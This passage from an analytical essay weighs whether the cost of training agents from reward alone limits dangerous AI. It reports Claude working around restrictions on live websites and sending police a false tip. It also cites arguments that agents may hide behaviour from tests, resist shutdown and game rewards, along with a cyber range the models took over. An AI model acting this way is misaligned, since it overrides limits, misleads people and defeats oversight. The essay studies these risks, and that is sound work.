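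Richard Sutton doubts that any simulator can be good enough. His "big world hypothesis", developed with his former student Khurram Javed, holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation of it needs constant updating (Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*). Sutton has acted on this view. He left the programmer John Carmack's company to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

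David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, appears to be taking the opposite approach. Huang and Lin write that its agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", from simple movements up to major discoveries. Another investor, Lightspeed, mentions "engineering environments" on its page *Ineffable Intelligence*. The company is also preparing to compute on a large scale, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that it will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips on Google Cloud.

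Three of the six people whom Kahn reports joining Silver as "cofounders" in September 2026 co-authored the AlphaStar paper with him: Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps. AlphaStar relied on human games, and they now plan to do without such data in a much larger world. Silver's reasons are scientific rather than economic. He told Physics World that supplying human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. An investor who shares this aim may accept a very high cost.

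The driving policies showed, though, that a simulator doesn't have to cover everything. A dangerous agent might need simulated training in only a few domains, such as computer networks and written persuasion.

Training an agent to persuade people in writing requires simulated people, and the obvious way to simulate them is with language models. The agent could start from random weights and earn a reward whenever it persuaded one of these models. It would have no pretraining, but everything it learned about people would come from models trained on human text. It might also learn phrases that persuade language models but not people.

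The best supported of the three premises is that no simulator covers people, institutions and computer systems together. But it supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because an agent can do great harm without being competent at everything people do.

### Paying once and copying the result

OpenAI Five's 159 million parameters fit in about 640 megabytes at four bytes each. Training took ten months, but anyone with the file could copy it in minutes. A high training cost therefore limits who can make the first agent of a given kind, but does little to limit how many copies follow. A government or large company that could use the agent a million times might accept a budget that would be unreasonable for a single fraud.

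This matters most if the copied agent can learn new things quickly. The hide-and-seek agents couldn't, since hundreds of millions of games gave them little help with other tasks. DeepMind tried to train this ability directly. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes an agent, AdA, that learned without human data and received a reward only while it met its goal.

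AdA receives first-person images of a simulated three-dimensional world whose rules change from task to task. In one task, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn the pair into other objects. Some of the rules are hidden, so AdA has to experiment to find out which objects to combine.

An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory. It had between one and six attempts at each task in training, so it could earn more reward by using the early ones to find out how the task worked. After training, the researchers froze its weights, so it could store what it learned about a new task only in its memory.

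The main version trained for 100 billion steps, drawn from a pool of 25 billion tasks. AdA acts 7.5 times a second, so its experience comes to

100 billion steps ÷ 7.5 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 420 years

This leaves out the practice of a smaller agent, also trained from scratch, whose decisions guided AdA for the first four billion steps.

AdA scored higher with more attempts on more than 80% of the new test tasks. Even 13 attempts, the most in this test, take less than nine minutes. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose about as steeply as that of human players, although the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. After 420 simulated years of training, AdA could therefore learn many unfamiliar tasks at roughly a human pace.

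AdA networks of the same size did better on new tasks when they had trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million. This supports the hide-and-seek researchers' expectation that more varied environments would produce skills that transfer better. Choosing tasks at the edge of AdA's ability also worked much better than choosing them at random.

But AdA adapted only to tasks that resembled its training. It failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another, because this situation almost never came up in training. Every task was also short, and the world returned to its starting state after each attempt. A swindler can't start over with the same victim in this way, because the victim remembers the failed attempt.

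Quick adaptation weakens the argument from cost for short tasks, but much less for the long ones that matter most for dangerous agency. To learn to adapt over months, an agent would probably need to practice on tasks that last for months, where feedback is slow. Language models also take a lot of data and compute to train and then adapt quickly, as GPT-6 Astra did in the small puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

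### A high cost would make control easier

Even if the samples and compute required don't make dangerous agents impossible, they affect whether anyone could prevent them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that agents that plan over long periods have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, whether or not they learned through reinforcement learning.

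Tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, because it might recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Controls on resources work only if the resources are scarce and visible. A government can find a training run that needs a large data centre. But if Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligent AI once the method is known, and watching data centres will help only a little.

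Existing agents show how hard it would be to set a limit. OpenAI Five's optimisers used about 6.7 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ that a large language model may use today, so it would have fallen well below a threshold designed for language models. OpenAI Five was unusual for its 45,000 years of simulated practice, which a regulator can't easily count from outside.

### What pretrained agents did in 2026

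Developers don't need the samples and compute that learning from reward alone takes, because they can start with a pretrained model, which already succeeds often enough for rewards to improve it. Two reports from late 2026 show what agents trained this way can do.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range, a simulated network for practising attacks, imitated a well-protected company with no deliberately planted weakness. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

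The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The results therefore show that the models are very skilled with computer systems, but not that they could succeed against active defenders. Still, each success cost a few hundred dollars or less in a typical run, in a domain where an agent with random weights would struggle to type a single useful command.

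In the other report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on live websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

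Anthropic considers the effects minimal, and the police site treated the tip as spam, but the company still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These incidents fall far short of a long campaign against human resistance. But they happened in the real world rather than a simulator, and they are evidence that agents can cause trouble there well before they have all the skills in the definition of dangerous agency.

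Pretraining therefore makes the argument much less reassuring. Its conclusion may be right for years about agents that learn from reward alone, even if agents pretrained on human text acquire the same skills much sooner.

### Skill and motive

We can't infer what an agent would use a skill for from the number of samples or amount of compute it needed to learn it. However much it needed, the agent may be harmless or dangerous, depending on what its training has led it to pursue.

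Silver and Sutton propose to steer agents with a reward that users help to shape. A neural network would turn a request such as "improve my fitness" into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust that reward according to how satisfied the user was. They argue that people could correct a bad goal step by step before it did much harm, but accept that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to understand.

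In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will learn from reward but thinks this plan would fail. An agent that earns reward for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force its user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. Today, developers notice such behaviour, change the reward and train again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction, because it can then hide its behaviour until nobody can stop it.

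Byrnes thinks pretrained models are safer in this respect because they take much of their behaviour from people, most of whom care about others. An agent trained from reward alone would not get its behaviour this way. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that, without a conceptual breakthrough, AI of the kind he expects would pursue its goals ruthlessly and not care whether people live or die. If he is right, the large number of samples and amount of compute needed to learn from reward alone have had a second benefit by pushing developers towards systems that start out more like people.

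That benefit may shrink as developers add more training with rewards after pretraining. Byrnes sees small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour in models trained this way. Claude's habit of working around restrictions might be a mild example, since an agent rewarded for finishing tasks has a reason to treat restrictions as obstacles. Anthropic's report doesn't establish that training with rewards caused the habit, though.

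Byrnes is now looking for a reward that would give an agent something like human social instincts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that someone who has discovered how the cortex learns asks him what reward function to write. In his 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, he said that neither he nor anyone else had a good plan yet.
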